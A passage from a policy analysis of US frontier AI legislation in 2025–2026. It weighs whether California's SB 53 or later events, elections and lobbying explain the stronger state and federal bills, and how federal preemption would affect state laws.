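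Floor preemption could also lose the bill the support it needs to pass. Uniform rules are the main thing the industry wants from Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding "a patchwork of state regulations" among the July bill's purposes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would help only if it preempted state law. A floor would let the patchwork continue, which may be why Obernolte has not signed on. In August, the Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) had warned that the fight over preemption might keep a law the country needed from passing.

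### What else could have produced the stronger bills

Copied text is the clearest sign of the first laws' influence. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both reused SB 53's definitions, and the FRONTIER Act also kept SB 53's four incident categories, correcting two of them. Supporters of a modest law predicted roughly this, since later drafters could work on the gaps without starting again.

But CSIS has another explanation for the resemblance, which it calls coevolution. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, before any of the state bills. Many of the same researchers, advocacy groups and companies then worked on all the texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. When the same people work on several laws, the laws may be similar even if none of them causes the next. Senators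 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also proposed a stronger federal measure in autumn 2025, at about the same time as SB 53. It would have developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release.

The best-developed argument for a modest law has also not yet been fairly tested, because these bills were written too early to use California's first summary of incident reports. Their drafters may still have learned something from the frameworks and model reports that companies publish.

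A simpler explanation is that events prompted the stronger laws. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented hacking abilities. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June made the reviews voluntary. The Illinois legislature passed its audit law in the same period. The summer's break-ins came too late to explain that law or most of the FRONTIER Act, whose printed text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. They could explain why Trahan wanted a stricter version by November.

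Public opinion made it easier for legislators to act. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view held by 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

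Legislators can learn little from either result about voters' views on catastrophic risk. A voter who is angry that a data centre is raising local electricity prices could give NBC the same answer as one who fears an engineered virus. Someone who told Annenberg that the government had done too little might have been thinking of fake videos or lost jobs. The answers show support for regulating AI in general, and advocates of a release ban would need a poll on that specific policy.

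Industry lobbying mostly opposed stronger laws. Companies helped to get audits out of the California and New York bills but failed to do so in Illinois. The trade group CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is better evidence of the industry's goals than of the value of preemption.

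The November elections changed who would write the federal bill. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Trahan published her outline 16 days later. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The July bill had three Republican sponsors. State laws don't need the president's signature, and Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments than before.

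All of this happened within fourteen months, which makes it almost impossible to measure the effect of the first laws alone. Legislators in every state saw the same incidents, and the elections changed many legislatures at once. States that copied SB 53 were probably more worried about AI to begin with, so comparing them with other states would exaggerate the law's influence. We also can't observe what would have happened in 2026 if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too.

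The record is more informative about how a first law might do harm. California and Illinois added auditing rules within a year of SB 53, so passing it does not seem to have made legislators very complacent. The fear of a federal ceiling has much better support. Three of the four federal proposals would have overridden state laws, and one of the sponsors' reasons was that several states already had them.

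Congress will probably not settle the matter soon. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, discussed preemption at a conference in Washington. Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, while Schruers expected some progress but doubted it would go far. Fiefia still criticized the three-year bar, although the FRONTIER Act's own bar on state rules would be permanent.

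Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, HB 286, in the Utah legislature in 2027, and legislators there are considering whether to make audits mandatory. The bill failed in early 2026, when California's SB 53 was already in force. So if a stricter version passes under the same president, the incidents and elections since then will be a more likely explanation than California's example.
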